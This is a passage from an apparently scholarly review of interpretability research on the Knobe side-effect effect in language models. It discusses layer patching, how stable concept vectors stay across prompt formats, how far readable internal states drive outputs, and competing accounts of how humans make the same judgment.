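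The minimum gap should also be low no matter where in the model the effect arises. The gap is the fine-tuned model's when no layers are replaced, and it should be close to the pretrained model's, which is small, when all of them are. If each of 32 layers contributed equally to the effect, patching after layer 8 would leave three quarters of the gap, after layer 16 half, and after the last layer none. The minimum would be zero even though no layer mattered more than any other.

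How the harm-help gap declines from layer to layer is more informative than its lowest point. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) takes this approach to a different question, fitting a single step to the curve of how often patching at each layer flips the answer. It also patches irrelevant tokens as a control. A sharp step in the harm-help gap would suggest that a few layers produce most of it.

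The results suggest that the upper layers can't produce the effect alone. For further tests, Raimondi and colleagues chose a central layer with a low gap in each model: layer 11 in Llama, 15 in Mistral and 19 in Gemma. Llama has 32 layers, so about two thirds of them remained fine-tuned, but the gap was still low. This suggests that the effect requires changes in the lowest third of the model, which fits poorly with a bias stored in middle-to-late layers. Alternatively, the upper layers may work badly with input they were not trained on.

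A fairer test of one layer would replace only its update and leave the rest of the stream fine-tuned:

$$h^{(l)} = h_f^{(l-1)} + u_p^{(l)}\big(h_f^{(l-1)}\big)$$

where $f$ marks the fine-tuned model and $p$ the pretrained one. If changing one update in this way removed the gap, the layer would deserve to be called critical.

#### What else the patch removes

A model that gives every story the same number, or ignores the question, would also have a gap of exactly zero. Raimondi and colleagues report the gap after patching but not the two averages behind it, so their figures don't show whether the patched model judges harm and help alike or no longer judges them.

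They did check on four standard tests whether the patched models kept their general abilities, and they describe the losses as minor. On two of the tests, though, the patch undid much of what fine-tuning had changed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a knowledge test, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| Model | Test | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Patched |
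|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 63 | 68 | 64 |
| | TruthfulQA | 45 | 54 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 59 | 53 | 59 |
| | TruthfulQA | 43 | 56 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 69 | 72 | 70 |
| | TruthfulQA | 45 | 60 | 55 |

In Mistral, a ten-point fall on one test and a six-point rise on the other nearly cancel in the average. All three patched models moved most of the way back to the pretrained score on MMLU. The pretrained models also score fairly well on these tests, so a good score doesn't show that a patched model can still rate intention on a scale. When Nguyen and Salim reduced a model's attention to a statement, they also checked its answers to a closely related question. The equivalent check here would be whether the patched models still rate deliberate harm above accidental harm.

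Even a perfect patch would have covered only one way of asking the question, since Raimondi and colleagues used the same template throughout. They did so because minor rephrasing is known to change people's moral judgments. A fixed template makes the stories comparable, but this sensitivity to wording is also a reason to try several templates. Their fine-tuned models might have a gap of 1.6 under this template and none under another, and the layers that matter might also differ.

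They also call the effect a bias and its removal a repair. But if the concept reading of the Knobe effect is right, a patch that removed only the effect would remove part of the folk concept.

### One direction in five formats

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, tested how much a model's internal states change with the format of the prompt. They studied 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as comforting and tormenting. For each pair, two language models wrote matched stories from a shared setup, one for each side. The researchers then ran the stories through six models: the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

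To make a concept vector, they averaged the residual stream at a given layer over the tokens of each story, leaving out the first 50, and then over 1,000 stories for each side. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{comforting} - \bar{h}_{tormenting}$$

It points from the typical activations for one kind of story to those for the other. Researchers compare two such vectors by the cosine of the angle between them,

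$$\cos\theta = \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\|v_1\|\,\|v_2\|}$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Among lists of thousands of numbers, two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0.

Scherbakov and colleagues presented each story in five formats: alone, under a heading that named both opposites, as a user's message, as a chatbot's reply, and as a reply to a request that named both opposites. The average cosine between vectors from different formats ranged from about 0.90 to 0.98. Within one format, vectors from two separate halves of the stories had a cosine of 0.994 or more, so the format has a small but real effect.

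Some concepts shifted more than others. The next table gives each concept an agreement score based on the cosines between its vectors in the three chat formats, where 1 means the vectors are identical.

| Pair of opposites | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working backward from the goal / only forward from what is given | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.894 |
| Mentioning one's training / avoiding it | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.886 |
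| Verbosity / terseness | 0.933 | 0.918 | 0.894 |
| Median of all pairs | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Physical violence / physical safety | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.967 |
| Comforting / tormenting | 0.982 | 0.979 | 0.967 |

The vectors that shifted most concern how a response is produced and presented, while those that shifted least mostly concern emotion, morality and physical harm. Scherbakov and colleagues attribute this to register, saying that a new format changes the style of the text and, with it, the vectors that represent style. This explanation can't be complete, because formality versus casualness is one of the six most stable pairs.

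The results also bear on the Knobe study. The first two formats used the pretrained models and the other three used the fine-tuned ones, so some of the cosines of 0.90 and above compare the same concept before and after fine-tuning. Two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, appear in both studies. If the direction that separates violence from safety is already nearly the same in their pretrained versions as in their fine-tuned ones, a failure to represent the harm is unlikely to explain why the pretrained versions showed no Knobe effect.

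But this is a weak test of sensitivity to wording, because the story stayed the same in all five formats and the vectors come only from its tokens. Nobody asked the model for a verdict. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared stories from different generators, which differ in wording and content, the typical cosine fell to about 0.87, though the vectors still separated the two kinds of story almost perfectly.

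Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers worked very well on simple statements in their original wording. They did worse as typos, inverted word order or translation made the text less like the model's training data, and the same happened in all ten models tested. Haller and colleagues retrained the classifiers on the altered statements, so the decline didn't happen because the classifiers had learned only the original wording.

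### Stable states that do not drive the answer

A direction can be the same in every format and still have little effect on the verdict. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found this in four models on tasks such as giving a word's opposite. They ranked the models' attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, by how much each head's output helped produce the right answer. They also ranked the heads by how consistently each one represented the relation, such as "opposite of", across open-ended questions in English, the same type of question in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

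The two top-20 lists shared at most four heads in any model. Summing the outputs of the heads that drove the answers gave nearly perpendicular vectors for open-ended and multiple-choice questions, even when the relation was the same.

In one example, the prompt to Llama 3.1 70B mixed pairs of opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". Adding the answer-driving vector from English open-ended questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The corresponding vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because multiple-choice answers begin with a bracket. The format-stable vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 and 35 points. The format-stable vectors could strengthen a relation already present in the prompt, but they did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of it.

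These are word relations rather than case judgments, so verdicts about intention might work differently. The result still shows that a cosine of 0.95 is not enough to infer that a vector produces the model's answers. When Scherbakov and colleagues added their vectors to the stream, the models' writing moved towards the concept. The vectors can therefore influence text, but a model may not rely on them when it judges a vignette. Scherbakov and colleagues also warn that a strong reading on a vector may come from a related direction.

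The gap between what researchers can read from a model and what the model uses also appears in ordinary categories. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, 2026) read an item's category from the model's activations, then tried to change the model's answer by swapping one category's vector for another's. For living things in Qwen3 14B, they read the right category 80% of the time, but the swap worked only 12% of the time. A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may store the same information in several places.

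A model's internal state can even be the same while its answer differs. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave Llama 3.2 3B five wordings of an instruction to count, where the right answer was 10. Under two of them, the internal state entering a late layer pointed to 10, but the model answered 14 to one and 10 to the other. A researcher who had looked only at that layer would have reported a stable state, even though the answer changed with the wording.

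The missing experiment on the chairman case would combine these methods. A researcher could build a vector from stories in which people act intentionally or unintentionally, excluding stories about side effects, and test whether the chairman's harm shifts the model's residual stream along that vector more than his help does. Removing that shift should then eliminate the difference between the harm and help verdicts across several phrasings and response formats, without changing verdicts on clearly deliberate or clearly accidental acts.

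### No agreed human process to compare with

Neither the patching study nor the concept vectors show that an internal direction plays the same role in a model that the concept plays in human judgment. Showing this would require an account of how people make these judgments, and the evidence on how they do so conflicts.

Ngo and colleagues argue that the human asymmetry has two sources. In a brain-scanning experiment, people who reacted more negatively to a harm story rated the harm as more intentional, while their reactions to help stories made no difference. They rated help as less intentional when they thought the behaviour was rarer. Activity in the amygdala, a region associated with emotion, predicted people's emotional reactions to harm and, through those reactions, their ratings of intention. But *Cold Side-Effect Effect* reports three studies that found no link between anger and ratings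 of intention.

If Ngo and colleagues are right, a model that judged both kinds of story by a single direction, from harmful to helpful, would differ from people even if its ratings of those stories all matched theirs. The difference should show in stories that vary how common the helpful behaviour is without changing how much good it does, because this would change people's ratings but not the model's.
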